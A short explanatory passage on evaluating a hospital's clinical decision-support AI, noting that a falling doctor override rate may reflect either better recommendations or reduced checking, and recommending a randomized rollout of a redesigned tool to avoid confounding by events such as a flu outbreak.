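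The override rate alone should not trigger a redesign. Ward A's rate would fall if the AI improved and doctors had fewer mistakes to correct, but it would also fall if they stopped checking its recommendations.

The hospital should give the redesigned tool to a random half of its doctors first. If everyone switched on the same day, a flu outbreak that changed which drugs patients needed could look like an effect of the new design.
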